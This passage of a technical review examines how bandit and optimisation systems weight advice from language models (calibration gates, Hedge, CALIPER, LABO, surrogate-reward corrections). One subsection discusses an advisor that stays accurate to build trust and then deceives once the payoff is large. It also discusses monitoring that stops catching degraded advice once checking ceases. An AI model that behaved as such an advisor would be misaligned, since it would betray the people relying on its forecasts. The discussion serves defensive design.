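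With 10,000 answers, Qwen's travel advice increased regret by 2.5% with no answers flipped, 2.1% with 30% flipped and 0.6% with 50% flipped. These figures don't support Bayley and colleagues' statement that the advice became steadily worse as they added noise. Scrambling systematically wrong advice should make it less harmful, but these differences are within the margins of error.

### The prior-error term

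To explain when advice helps, Bayley and colleagues derive a quantity they call B₀:

B₀ = √[(θ₀ − θ*)ᵀ A₀ (θ₀ − θ*)]

Here θ₀ is the vector of coefficients the learner estimates from the advice alone, θ* is the vector of true coefficients, and A₀ is the matrix that has accumulated the contexts of the simulated answers. B₀ is large when the learner has received a lot of advice about certain features and that advice is wrong. In the one-number version of LinUCB, B₀ is √A₀ times the error of the estimate. If the advice is off by 0.1, B₀ is 1 when A₀ is 100, and 10 when A₀ is 10,000. If the errors in the advice are purely random, the error of the estimate shrinks as advice accumulates, so B₀ levels off.

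The upper bound on regret contains B₀ as an added term, because the learner's uncertainty bonus must cover both ordinary noise and the error in the advice, and the bound grows with that bonus. A learner without advice starts with all coefficients at zero, so its own B₀ is the length of the vector θ*. Bayley and colleagues conclude that advice should help if its B₀ is smaller than this length. This condition is strict, since for an article with a click rate of 12%, advice with A₀ = 100 would have to be within 1.2 percentage points of the truth. Advice that fails the condition may still help, because the condition compares upper bounds and actual regret can be far below them.

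The researchers estimated B₀ for every model on every survey, using 10,000 answers without added noise. Within each survey, a lower B₀ always went with a better result:

| Survey | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines: B₀ | 44.4 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 62.3 |
| Vaccines: change in regret | −11.5% | −9.5% | −10.6% | −7.1% |
| Immigration: B₀ | 56.2 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 56.9 |
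| Immigration: change in regret | −0.5% | 0.0% | +1.4% | −0.2% |
| Travel: B₀ | 26.9 | 28.1 | 28.2 | 28.9 |
| Travel: change in regret | −3.8% | −2.6% | −0.8% | +2.5% |

If the two rankings were unrelated, they would match on all three surveys about once in 14,000 tries. But B₀ values are not comparable between surveys. A B₀ of 62.3 went with a clear gain on vaccines, while 28.9 went with a loss on travel, so no single cut-off separates good advice from bad. The researchers also had to estimate the true coefficients from the complete set of human answers, which a new site does not have. A site could fit the same regression to pilot data from random showings, but with few clicks, noise in the regression would inflate B₀.

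A second language model may not expose a systematic error either. Samani and Atkeson note that every language model underestimated the same property in the molecule search used to test CALIPER, so no reweighting of the models' predictions could remove the error.

### Bad advice behind a good average

A single running error for the whole site can hide poor advice to one group of readers. Suppose the model's forecasts are unbiased for 90% of readers, with an error of 0.07. The other 10% read mainly in a language the model handles badly, and its forecasts for them are 0.3 too high, which raises their error to 0.16. The average error across all readers is 0.079, so with λ = 0.3 and η = 10, everyone's advice gets a weight of about 0.136. If the smaller group's error were recorded separately, its advice would get a weight of 0.061.

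A separate record for each group takes longer to fill. A group with 10% of the readers adds one error to its record every ten rounds, so a half-life of 13.5 errors lasts about 135 rounds of site traffic. Starting each group's record at the site-wide error and defining only a few groups keeps the early weights reasonable.

The evidence also has to come from the situations in which the advice will be used. Samani and Atkeson give the example of BORA, a search algorithm that asks a language model for suggestions only when its own search has stalled. BORA's record therefore covers the model's performance only in stalled searches and may poorly predict its performance at other stages.

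Rare large errors are harder to catch because the record may not contain any yet. In the mushroom problem, an advisor that is always off by 4 points has the same mean squared error, 16, as one that is right 99% of the time and off by 40 points otherwise. The first advisor's errors are too small to make the worse choice between eating and declining look better. The second may recommend a poisonous mushroom once in 100 rounds, for a loss of 40 points. More than a third of 100-round runs would contain no such error, so the advisor's measured error in those runs would be zero.

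The gate would also respond weakly to the error. With the sharpness rescaled to the mushroom rewards (η = 0.00625), one miss of 40 points lowers a previously perfect advisor's weight only to 61% of the base weight. Raising η would lower the weight further, but only after the first such mistake.

Pseudo-observations reduce the effect of a single mistake of this kind. At a weight of 0.1, a forecast that is 40 points too high adds 4 points to an arm's summed rewards, which raises the average by 0.2 points if the record holds 20 outcomes. A system that acts on each forecast directly is exposed to the full 40-point error.

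Samani and Atkeson point out that standard methods of combining noisy sources assume normally distributed errors, so they give an occasional huge error the same weight as an ordinary one. They recommend robust filters, which give outliers less weight. On the news site, a simple version would limit how far a forecast can be from the learner's own estimate before the forecast enters the record, while still scoring the original forecast for the gate. The limit also weakens good advice about articles the learner has misjudged.

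For errors that must not happen even once, they recommend an independently verified check that works regardless of the advisor's record, such as a program that rejects every plan that breaks the rules. Another language model is a poor substitute. When GPT-4 also judged plans in the block-rearranging study, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected only 1 of 55 valid ones. A designer who counted only the valid plans it rejected would have thought it an excellent filter.

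### When the advisor changes

Suppose an update by the provider makes the model's forecasts 0.3 too high for all readers, which raises the expected error from 0.07 to 0.16. With λ = 0.3, η = 10 and β = 0.95, the weight falls from 0.149 towards 0.061. Because the running error lags, an article the site isn't showing receives about 1.3 outcomes' worth of advice more than it would if the gate reacted at once. With β = 0.99, it receives about 7 outcomes' worth more.

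At β = 0.95, the weight that remains after the delay does more damage than the delay. That weight is 0.061 per round, so the article receives another 6 outcomes' worth of bad advice every 100 rounds, even though with a bias of 0.3 any number of predictions together is worth less than one outcome. A faster record would not solve this. The site needs a sharper gate, a cap on the total weight, or a rule that stops the advice once the measured bias exceeds a limit.

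Bayley and colleagues found signs that such changes happen while the model's name stays the same. They collected answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo in January and February 2025, and again in September and October. The table gives the reduction in regret from unaltered answers.

| Survey and number of answers | Early 2025 | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, 1,000 | 17.6% | 7.2% |
| Immigration, 1,000 | 13.0% | 0.9% |
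| Immigration, 10,000 | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Travel, 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.6% |

The later version was worse in all four cases, so a designer can't assume that updates improve the advice. For vaccines with 10,000 answers, Bayley and colleagues report similar performance in both periods. But the two sets of results are identical to two decimal places at all three noise levels, including the margins, which suggests that someone copied the same column into both tables.

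In the early results, regret fell by 7.7% with 1,000 vaccine answers even when half of them were flipped, which means they carried no information. This may be because any additional data shrinks the uncertainty bonus. These experiments used α = 10, a large value for rewards of 0 and 1, so the learner may have explored too much without advice. Some of the apparent benefit of advice could therefore have come from reduced exploration. A comparison with an unadvised learner at a smaller α would test this.

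Samani and Atkeson recommend recording every change to the system and measuring the advisor again after each one, but they warn that several things often change at once. When one team moved AI agents that controlled 3D printing to a new printer, the documentation the agents received changed too, so either change could have caused a difference in performance. On the news site, logging the exact model version and prompt with each forecast would at least show which forecasts were made under the same conditions. After a known update, the site could restart the record and give the new version little weight until it has results of its own.

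### When a closed gate stops asking

A site that pays for every query has a reason to stop querying the model once the weight on its advice is near zero. With no new forecasts to score, the running error stays the same and the gate can never reopen. Trust can also stay high because checking has stopped. In an example from Samani and Atkeson, a system that stops checking GPT-4's plans because most have been valid would not notice if they later got worse.

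Bad luck alone can shut such a gate. On the example site with β = 0.95, a perfect forecaster's running error averages 0.066 with a standard deviation of 0.032. If the site stopped asking for advice at an error of 0.13, a few clicks in quick succession would eventually push it over the limit, probably within several hundred rounds.

To avoid this, the site can keep querying the advisor in a random 10% of rounds. This cuts the number of queries by 90%, but raises the half-life of the record to about 135 rounds. The rounds have to be random because querying only in quiet hours would measure how well the advisor predicts the clicks of night-time readers. The site can also test the advisor on data from earlier readers, but only for articles whose outcomes it recorded.

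### An advisor that is accurate until it matters

Every check so far assumes that past errors predict future ones. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) analysed a situation where this assumption fails. Someone must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are unknown, judging only by what the adviser does. A friendly adviser gives accurate information, and a hostile one does too, as long as the trust this earns is worth more to it than the gain from lying now. Eventually the hostile adviser may benefit more from lying to "cash in" on its reputation. Until then, the two advisers can have identical records, in which case no statistic computed from those records can tell them apart.

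*Too good to be truthful* (Schottmüller, 2016) models a decision maker who fires an adviser once the adviser seems likely to be incompetent. In this model, pushing a personal agenda becomes more attractive to the adviser as their reputation for competence improves.

The size of the stakes matters too. Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that, when the honesty score moves slowly and conditions are constant, a seller who alternates between building up trust and exploiting it earns no more than one who holds the score at a well-chosen level. In their simulations, alternating did earn more when seasonal demand made trust worth more at some times than at others. They also show that the seller's gain from managing the score comes entirely from undetected lies. With their default settings, the seller makes a sale in 42% of periods when buyers take the score at face value, and in 30% when buyers know the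 detection rate and correct for it.

Publishers write the titles that go into the language model's prompt, so a publisher could try to word one to make the click forecast too high on the day of an important story, even if the model has no motive to deceive the site. The model can also be accurate on everyday articles and wrong about the unusual ones that draw the most readers, without anyone intending it.

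The best protection is a limit on the advisor's influence that does not depend on its track record. With a base weight of 0.3 and forecasts between 0 and 1, one round of false forecasts can change each article's summed clicks by at most 0.3. A system that counts one forecast as 1,000 showings, the setting that worked best for LOLA on past headlines, gives a single false forecast more than 3,000 times as much influence.

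## Judging the advisor against an alternative forecast

No forecaster can predict clicks without error, but the gate described so far lowers the advisor's weight as its error rises above zero. A better test is whether the advisor's forecast is more accurate than the one the learner would use without it. When readers are hard to predict, both forecasts have large errors, and only the difference between those errors is a reason to change the weight.

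### Weights that depend on differences in error

Hedge, a standard algorithm for combining sources of advice, makes this comparison. It adds up each source's past losses and gives source i the share

share_i = exp(−ηL_i) / Σ_j exp(−ηL_j)

L_i is source i's total loss, here the sum of its squared errors, and the sum in the denominator runs over all sources. Samani and Atkeson list Hedge among the classical methods for setting a language model's influence and advise scoring every source on the same inputs.

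With two sources, an advisor and a reference forecast, the advisor's share is

1 / (1 + exp(η(L_adv − L_ref)))

If unpredictable readers add 10 to the total errors of both the advisor and the alternative forecast, Hedge gives the advisor the same share of the weight as before. The calibration gate uses only the numerator of Hedge's formula, with average error in place of total error. Without the denominator, the noise doesn't cancel, so noisy outcomes lower the advisor's weight.

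To see the cancellation in a single round, suppose the advisor forecasts a, the reference forecasts c and the true click rate is p. The expected squared errors are (a − p)² + p(1 − p) and (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The noise floor p(1 − p) is the same in both, which leaves an expected difference of

(a − p)² − (c − p)²

The difference between the two forecasts' squared errors still fluctuates with the actual clicks, but much less than either error does when the forecasts are close together. On the earlier example site, where half the articles have a click rate of 14% and the other half 1.2%, a perfect forecaster's squared error averages 0.0661, and a constant forecast of the base rate averages 0.0702. The site would need about 9,500 rounds for the gap to reach twice its standard error if it averaged only the perfect forecaster's errors and compared the result with a known 0.0702, but only about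 260 if it averaged the difference between the two errors in each round.

The table gives the advisor's share against the base rate on this site, starting from equal shares with η = 0.5. It uses expected losses, so shares in a real run would fluctuate around these values.

| Advisor | 100 rounds | 500 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 2,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the true click rates | 55% | 74% | 89% | 98% |
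| Always states the average rate | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Doubles the true click rates | 43% | 19% | 5% | 0.3% |

The calibration gate gave the perfect forecaster a weight of 0.155 and the constant forecast 0.149, however long the site ran. Under Hedge, the gap grows because losses accumulate. It would not grow if the same formula used the average difference in loss. Even with η = 10, the perfect forecaster's share would stay at 51% and the doubling advisor's at 49%.

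Using totals makes the shares slow to respond to change. If the perfect forecaster started doubling its forecasts after 1,000 rounds, it would keep its lead for about 700 more rounds. Discounting old losses speeds up the response but also limits how far apart the shares can move.

Hedge also comes with a guarantee. Suppose the site blends the two forecasts in proportion to their shares. With η = 0.5 and forecasts between 0 and 1, exp(−0.5 × squared error) is a concave function of the forecast, so the blend's value in each round is at least the weighted average of the two sources' values. Multiplying over all rounds gives

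exp(−0.5 L_blend) ≥ ½ exp(−0.5 L_best)

and therefore L_blend ≤ L_best + 2 ln 2. The blend's total squared error is at most 1.39 higher than that of the better source, for any sequence of clicks. Over 1,000 rounds on the example site, that is a third of the perfect forecaster's expected lead of 4.1. Over 100 rounds the expected lead is only 0.41, so the guarantee is too loose to be of use in an experiment of that length.

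### Rescaling before comparing

Despite its perfect ranking of the articles, the doubling advisor loses to the base rate under Hedge. Meteorologists express such comparisons as a skill score:

skill = 1 − (advisor's error / reference's error)

Against the base rate, the perfect forecaster has a skill of 5.8% and the doubling advisor −8.2%. (Even perfect forecasts score low here because most of the error in predicting clicks is noise.)

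The site can recover the doubling advisor's knowledge by rescaling its forecasts before scoring them. The simplest method fits a straight line to earlier rounds:

corrected forecast = average click rate + slope × (forecast − average forecast)

For the doubling advisor, the right slope is 0.5, which turns 28% and 2.4% back into 14% and 1.2%. After this correction, its share grows like the perfect forecaster's. A slope estimated from 100 rounds is typically off by about 0.2, but an error that size reduces the corrected advisor's lead over the base rate by only about a sixth.

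The slope also exposes the advisor that swaps the two kinds of article, because its slope is −1.

### Choosing the reference

Samani and Atkeson warn that a reliability estimate is only as good as the reference it is measured against. An untrained LinUCB predicts zero for every article, which gives a squared error of 0.076 on the example site. Against this reference, an advisor that always answers 7.6% has positive skill despite using no information about the articles, and the doubling advisor has exactly zero skill. During the cold start, the site should therefore use the running average click rate as a reference alongside the learner's own estimate.

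Comparing the advisor with a well-trained learner can lead to the opposite mistake, discarding useful advice. In the earlier example of an article with 20 real outcomes, the learner's estimate is typically off by 5.9 percentage points, and the average of the advisor's 80 predictions by about 10. Hedge would eventually eliminate the advisor, but mixing in the advice at its best weight lowers the typical error to 5.1 points because the two sources make different errors.

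A better test is to compare a learner that uses the advice with one that doesn't. The site can run copies of the learner that give each prediction a weight of 0, 0.03, 0.1 or 0.3, feed them the same clicks, and use Hedge to weight their forecasts. This requires no extra queries to the language model, but for articles like the one in the example, it would take well over 1,000 rounds to confirm the improvement from 5.9 to 5.1 points.

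### CALIPER: a gate that can drop the advice

Chen and colleagues built such a comparison into CALIPER, the molecule search mentioned earlier. CALIPER measures one molecule at a time to find those that do well on two objectives, such as solubility and similarity to known drugs. Before the search starts, the model Qwen3.6-Flash scores every molecule three times, prompted as a specialist in one objective, then as a specialist in the other, and then as a generalist. Each of these "experts" predicts both objectives on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives a confidence rating.

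After each measurement, CALIPER updates its trust as follows:

1. Score each expert separately on each objective. The error ε is the distance between prediction and measurement, divided by a running scale for that objective. The reward is R = 0.5 − 0.5ε², with a floor of −2.
2. Update the expert's reputation K for that objective: K ← 0.985K + 0.45cR. The multiplier c is 1 if CALIPER ignores stated confidence and equals the stated confidence if it uses it in full.
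3. Weight the experts in proportion to exp(K/0.55). If all of them have poor reputations, shrink the whole group's influence.
4. Compare three options on all the measurements so far: use the combined predictions without stated confidence, use them with it, or drop them.
5. Mix the options according to the evidence, then choose the next molecule.

Steps 1 to 3 are a form of Hedge that gradually forgets. An exact prediction earns 0.5, and one that misses by twice the scale loses 1.5. Ignoring confidence, if one expert makes the first prediction and another makes the second, a single measurement changes the ratio of their weights by a factor of about five. Each expert has a separate reputation for each objective, so it can have influence on solubility, for example, without having any on drug-likeness.

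Ranking experts against one another can't show that all of them are bad, so step 4 includes the option to drop them. For each option, CALIPER subtracts the predictions from the measurements, fits a statistical model to the remainders, and computes their marginal likelihood. If subtracting the predictions lowers this likelihood, the predictions are doing harm.

The evidence score S for each option is the logarithm of the marginal likelihood divided by the number of measurements. CALIPER subtracts the score of the option without confidence, takes off a further 0.05 for dropping, and converts the results into probabilities with the same exponential formula as Hedge. When there are few measurements, it shrinks these probabilities by the factor

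κ = √(n / (n + 4))

and gives the rest to the option without confidence. The factor is 0.82 after 8 measurements and 0.94 after 30. Chen and colleagues call that option conservative, but it is conservative only about stated confidence. With little evidence, the predictions stay in.

Dividing by the number of measurements also keeps the gate from becoming decisive. Suppose dropping the predictions raises the log-probability by 0.3 per measurement, and the two options that keep them are tied. After 30 measurements, the evidence favours dropping them by about 8,000 to 1 (e⁹), but CALIPER's probability of dropping them is only about 37%. Making the gate eight times sharper did not help in the paper's tests, and on the solubility data the result fell from 0.756 to 0.742.

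CALIPER uses Hedge itself for a narrower decision about whether stated confidence should affect the reputations. It replays the history once with confidence and once without, then increases the share of the version that better predicts the newest measurement. Before each update, it subtracts the average of the two losses from each loss. This makes the computation more stable without affecting the resulting shares, which depend only on the difference between the losses.

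### Results on molecules

The cleanest comparison uses the same search method with no advice, with a fixed weight on the predictions, and with CALIPER. The table gives the final hypervolume, averaged over five runs, with standard errors. Hypervolume measures how good the discovered combinations of the two objectives are, and higher is better.

| Dataset | No advice | Fixed weight | CALIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
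| ESOL (solubility) | 0.7161 ± 0.0115 | 0.7256 ± 0.0141 | 0.7254 ± 0.0153 |
| FreeSolv (hydration) | 0.6218 ± 0.0000 | 0.5743 ± 0.0253 | 0.6218 ± 0.0000 |
| Lipophilicity (affinity for fat) | 0.9291 ± 0.0063 | 0.9282 ± 0.0097 | 0.9309 ± 0.0074 |

On ESOL, the fixed weight finished 0.0002 ahead of CALIPER. On FreeSolv, the search without advice already reached the best possible result for its pool of molecules, so CALIPER could at best match it, and it did. The other differences are smaller than the standard errors. The table is therefore some evidence that the gate protects against harmful advice, but not that gated advice is better than no advice.

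The protection also failed once. On a larger pool of Lipophilicity molecules, the search reached 0.9452 without advice, 0.9390 with a fixed weight and 0.9398 with CALIPER, so the gate removed only about an eighth of the harm. In a check on 50 molecules, the same experts had underestimated the first objective by 0.23 on average. Larger models underestimated it by more, Qwen3.7-Max by 0.30 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 0.37.

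In runs with a simpler search rule and ten seeds, CALIPER did better than the search without advice on ESOL (0.756 against 0.736) and FreeSolv (0.580 against 0.503), but no better on Lipophilicity. Most of the gain came from the reputations. Using them without the three-way choice gave 0.748 on ESOL and 0.570 on FreeSolv.

Reputations alone did not fully protect the search in a synthetic test where every expert was misleading. The search scored 0.436 without advice, 0.392 with a fixed weight and 0.426 with reputations, so reputations prevented about three quarters of the drop in score.

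Chen and colleagues list a moving average of each expert's reliability among their baselines but report no result for it. This comparison is the most relevant one for calibration gating because the moving average is the baseline most similar to the running error. It is still unknown whether CALIPER's comparisons work better than a moving average.

### Setting the strength of a prior from the data

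Marginal likelihood can also set a continuous weight. Zou and Liu asked language models for the coefficients of a regression and used the answers as the centre of a prior, a distribution that describes which coefficients are plausible before any data arrive. The prior's precision α determines how strongly it pulls the fit towards the model's answer. A model's stated uncertainty is a poor guide to the right precision, so they chose the α that gives the observed data the highest marginal likelihood. When that value is finite and above zero, it satisfies

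α = γ(α) / ‖m_fit(α) − m_LLM‖²

Here m_LLM is the list of coefficients from the language model, and m_fit is the compromise between that list and the data. The denominator is the squared distance between them. The numerator, γ, is the effective number of coefficients that the data determine:

γ(α) = Σ_j λ_j / (λ_j + ασ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and λ_j is large in directions about which the data are informative. In words, the precision is the number of well-determined coefficients divided by the squared distance the data have pulled the fit away from the model's answer. Both sides depend on α, so a program starts from a guess and recalculates until the value settles.

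When the features are uncorrelated and equally scaled, the result is a version of James–Stein shrinkage, a classical method for improving several estimates at once by pulling them towards a common point. If z is the ordinary least-squares estimate of p coefficients from n observations, the combined estimate is

m_LLM + (1 − (pσ²/n) / ‖z − m_LLM‖²) × (z − m_LLM)

with the factor in front of (z − m_LLM) set to zero if it would be negative. The ratio inside it compares the distance that noise alone would produce with the distance observed. With eight coefficients, 20 observations and σ² = 1, noise alone produces a squared distance of about 0.4. If the observed squared distance is 0.5, the estimate moves 80% of the way from the data to the model's answer. If it is 4, the estimate moves only 10% of the way.

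With at least five coefficients, this estimate has a lower expected total squared error than least squares, whatever the true coefficients are and however bad the model's answer is. This guarantee is only relative to least squares, which is a weak baseline in small samples. A prior centred on zero also improves on least squares, without using a language model. Zou and Liu show that, when both priors have the same fixed precision, the one centred on the model's answer gives a better estimate of a coefficient only if the answer is closer to the truth than zero is.

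### Eighteen outside tests

Zou and Liu wrote down a selection rule before retrieving the outside datasets, and used it to select 18 distinct problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite supplied the coefficients for the prior. With 20 observations and the model's own stated precision, this prior clearly beat the best prior centred on zero on six problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%. It was worse on four, by 8.8% to 57%, and on the other eight the difference was between −1.2% and +3.7%.

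The table shows six of the 18. The middle columns give the change in prediction error relative to the best zero-centred prior, so negative numbers are improvements. The last column refers to a hard gate that the researchers also tested.

| Problem | Model's own precision | Precision set from the data | Splits in which the hard gate accepted the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency of buildings | −7.4% | −1.5% | 85% |
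| Strength of concrete | −4.7% | −8.5% | 98% |
| Pharynx (synthetic) | −2.9% | +4.4% | 3% |
| Votes per person | +8.8% | +4.7% | 68% |
| Air quality | +17.5% | +4.3% | 100% |
| Pollen (synthetic) | +57.4% | +1.9% | 0% |

Setting the precision from the data greatly reduced the worst harm, but it removed most of the gain on energy efficiency and turned the gain on the pharynx data into a loss.

The hard gate accepted the model's answer if it was no farther from the coefficients fitted to the sample than zero was. On the air quality data, two features almost determine the outcome, so the fitted coefficients are far from zero and the test is easy to pass. The gate accepted the harmful answer every time. It also rejected the useful answer on the pharynx data in nearly every split.

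A mixture of two priors, one centred on the model's answer and a weak one centred on zero, was safer than the hard gate. It weights each prior by the probability that prior gives to the observed data. Across all 40 combinations of dataset and sample size, the mixture's relative regret (its shortfall against the best policy in the comparison) was at most 7.5%, while the hard gate's reached 13.9%. But the comparison appears to leave out the strongest zero-centred priors. On the air quality data with 20 observations, the mixture's regret was 0.0%, although the paper's other figures imply that it did about 4% worse than the best of those priors.

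The choice of reference also changes the overall verdict. The model's answer helped on 14 of the 18 problems, instead of six, when measured against the weak prior alone. In a separate test with randomly drawn true coefficients, the prior whose precision was set from the data did significantly worse than a zero-centred prior with a variance of 1, but no worse than one with a variance of 4.

Even where the advice is good, its advantage shrinks as data accumulate. On New York house sales from May and June 2026, after the models' training data ended, the prior with the model's own precision cut prediction error by 5.8% at 20 observations and 2.2% at 50, but had no advantage by 100.

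### Repeated answers are not separate sources

Asking the language model several times to give Hedge or a mixture more sources would help little, given the error correlations that Zou and Liu measured. At a correlation of 0.95, which is within the range they found, 20 answers are equivalent to 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.95) ≈ 1.05 independent ones.

Much of the shared error arose because the models tended to give the effect of each feature taken alone, while a regression coefficient is the effect with the other features held fixed. On California housing data, removing this part of the error lowered the correlations between different models' errors from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. Explicitly asking the models for effects with the other features held fixed did not solve the problem.

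Treating the answers as independent makes the pooled prior's intervals too narrow. When the researchers pooled 20 answers this way on a diabetes dataset, the intervals shrank around the same wrong values, and the share of true coefficients inside them fell from 76% with one answer to 10% with 20.

Copies of an advisor also distort Hedge's weights. When the example site runs Hedge with one doubling advisor and the base rate, the advisor's share of the weight falls to 5% after 1,000 rounds. If the site instead enters 20 identical copies of the advisor as separate sources, and all sources start with equal shares, the copies' combined share is still 53% after 1,000 rounds. The site can avoid this by splitting one starting share among all answers from the same model.

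A bias that different language models share cancels in Hedge, as noise does, so the shares would be the same whether the models were all accurate or all 0.3 too high. Samani and Atkeson therefore recommend checking each model's errors against an outside reference and modelling how those errors depend on one another.

### Close rivals in small samples

Even with the common noise removed, a short run leaves a lot of uncertainty. On the example site, a perfect forecaster would score worse than a constant base-rate forecast after 100 rounds about one time in eight. In the test with random coefficients, Zou and Liu's mixture still gave the misleading prior a weight of about 0.54 because the samples were too small to reject it. The mixture did little harm there because it also kept the weak prior.

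A sharp formula makes the uncertainty worse. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CauTion*, use a language model to help determine which variables in a dataset cause which. Several statistical algorithms vote on each pair of variables, and the language model helps to settle the disputed pairs. Its share of the decision depends on how far its accuracy and the algorithms' exceed the 50% expected from guessing:

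share = (acc_LLM − 0.5)³ / [(acc_LLM − 0.5)³ + (acc_alg − 0.5)³]

If the language model is right 80% of the time and the algorithms 90%, its share is 30%. But the method estimates the model's accuracy from only 30 pairs, so the standard error is about 7 percentage points. An estimate of 73% would give a share of 16%, and one of 87% would give 44%.

The 30 test pairs come from those on which all the algorithms agree, because the true answers are unknown. On the largest dataset, with 76 variables, the algorithms agreed on 96.6% of pairs and were right about 99.6% of those. These pairs are therefore a reasonable answer key, but the system needs the language model for the pairs on which the algorithms disagree. Peng and colleagues assume that the model's knowledge is equally good for both groups. The complete method made 28 errors in its network, compared with 69 for the next-best method that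 used a language model. The algorithms' votes also contributed to this result, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the trust formula.

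## Using advice in ways that tolerate miscalibration

Every gate described so far treats the advisor's forecasts as estimates of click rates, so forecasts that are double the true rates do harm until they are rescaled or given less weight. Some designs avoid this problem by using only part of the advice, such as how the forecasts differ between readers or which articles the advisor groups together. Others use the forecasts unchanged and limit the loss if they are wrong.

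### Correcting for which readers saw the article

Suppose 100 readers have seen an article and 10 of them clicked. The advisor's forecasts for these readers averaged 24%, while its forecasts for 1,000 readers who did not see the article averaged 20%. Both averages may be far too high. But the difference suggests that the 100 readers were keener on the article than most, so its observed click rate of 10% is probably too high as well. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, use this difference to correct the estimate:

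estimate = average outcome − c × (average forecast for readers who saw the article − average forecast for the others)

The factor c is the slope of a regression of clicks on forecasts among the n readers who saw the article, multiplied by N/(n + N), where N is the number of other readers. Here that fraction is 1,000/1,100 ≈ 0.91. It would be one half if N equalled n, and close to zero if N were much smaller than n. If c is 0.5, the estimate is 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.08. Statisticians call a quantity used in this way a control variate.

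Constant offsets and errors of scale cancel. An advisor that adds 30 points to every forecast raises both averages equally, so their difference doesn't change. If the advisor doubles every forecast, the difference doubles but c halves, so their product stays the same. Because each article has its own correction, the method even tolerates forecasts that rank the articles wrongly.

The algorithm of Ji and colleagues, MLA-UCB, plays the arm with the highest sum of this estimate and an uncertainty bonus. With enough data, the correction reduces the variance of the estimate to 1 − ρ² of its previous value, where ρ is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes for one arm. Regret falls by nearly the same proportion. If T is the number of rounds, σ² the variance of the rewards and Δ the gap between an inferior arm and the best one, the leading term of the regret from that arm is

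2Δ log T / log(1 + Δ² / (σ²(1 − ρ²)))

For a small gap, this is close to 2σ²(1 − ρ²) log T / Δ. The researchers prove the bound for normally distributed rewards and forecasts, and show that no algorithm that does reasonably well on all such problems can have a smaller leading term. In their simulations with five arms and 1,000 rounds, the best arm had the lowest average forecast, but regret fell roughly in proportion to ρ².

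On a news site, the gain would be small. Suppose half the readers click an article 14% of the time and the other half 1.2% of the time, and the advisor tells the two groups apart perfectly. Then ρ² is the resolution divided by the uncertainty, 0.0041/0.0702 ≈ 0.058, whether or not the advisor doubles its forecasts. The correction would cut regret by about 6%. In a test by Ji and colleagues on recorded data from a video app, the average ρ² was similar, at 0.073. When they used a free model's right and wrong answers to help choose between three commercial language models, the average ρ² was 0.146. In both cases, regret averaged over 1,000 runs fell roughly in proportion to ρ².

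The method also discards the advice a new site needs most during the cold start, which is how the candidate articles rank overall. If the advisor gives an article the same forecast for every reader, ρ is zero for that article and the forecast has no effect, even if the advisor ranks all five candidates correctly.

Estimating c takes data too. *No Free Lunch* (2025) analyses this kind of correction for normally distributed data. If the correlation is zero, the corrected estimate is always worse than the plain average. Otherwise it is better only above a minimum sample size. The variance formula of Ji and colleagues puts this minimum at about 2 + 1/ρ² outcomes if forecasts for other readers are unlimited. With a ρ² of 0.058, an article needs about 20 showings before the correction starts to help. (Clicks are not normally distributed, so this is only a rough guide.)

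For other kinds of reward, Ji and colleagues prove a similar result when the learner plays each arm for a batch of people at once. The theorem requires batches of at least 8(log T)⁴ people, where T is the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds, that is about 18,000 people per batch, although batches of 100 were enough to reduce regret in simulations.

MLA-UCB doesn't use the context when it chooses an arm. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) extends the idea to contextual bandits in two versions. The first corrects the predictions for bias and feeds them into the same regression as the real rewards. This version learns faster when the predictions are informative. The second also runs a standard contextual bandit. When the predictions are useless, it can fall back on that bandit and keep the bandit's usual regret guarantee.

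### A scaled prediction plus a learned correction

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LABO*, correct the scale of the predictions and also learn where they go wrong. LABO searches for good recipes, such as the composition of a material that separates xenon from krypton. A real experiment is expensive and a language model's prediction is cheap. For each candidate x, the method assumes

real result(x) = s × prediction(x) + δ(x)

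The scale s is a single number, fitted by least squares to the candidates that have both a prediction and a measurement. The discrepancy δ(x) is a smooth function learned from the residuals. If the model doubles every value, s will be about 0.5 and δ close to zero. If the model is too optimistic about only one type of recipe, δ becomes negative for that type. If the predictions are useless, s should end up near zero, and the search then depends on its experiments.

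A gate decides when to run an experiment. It computes the share of the total uncertainty that comes from the discrepancy:

share = Var(δ) / (s² Var(prediction) + Var(δ))

Here Var(prediction) is the uncertainty about what the language model would predict for this candidate. If the share is at most 0.75, LABO records the prediction and skips the experiment. For example, if the first term of the denominator is 0.04, a discrepancy variance of 0.06 gives a share of 0.60 and LABO skips the experiment, while a discrepancy variance of 0.16 gives a share of 0.80 and LABO runs it.

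A weakness of the share is that it is relative, so it can fall even when the total uncertainty about a candidate rises. If the first term rises to 0.10 and the discrepancy variance stays at 0.16, the share falls to 0.62, and LABO skips the experiment.

On all six tasks, LABO found better recipes than an ordinary search and three other methods that use language models, with the same number of real experiments and five runs per task. Replacing the predictions with random numbers on the xenon task made the result worse, so the content of the predictions mattered. Across thresholds from 0.60 to 0.85 on that task, the final score was highest at 0.75 (11.23), but its lead over 0.80 and 0.85 was smaller than the spread between runs.

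The gate is of little use to a news site, which has to show every reader an article anyway and so can't save money by skipping experiments. The site could still use the scaled prediction with a learned correction instead of pseudo-observations. It would learn the correction slowly, because clicks are much noisier than laboratory results.

### Using the model only to group the arms

In *Structure, Not Belief* (Kakaria, Kataria and Kotawala, 2026), the language model makes no forecasts. A learning algorithm shows several articles at a time and records the clicks on each. It uses Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible click rates for each article, draws a random value from each range, and shows the articles with the highest draws. The draws are normally independent.

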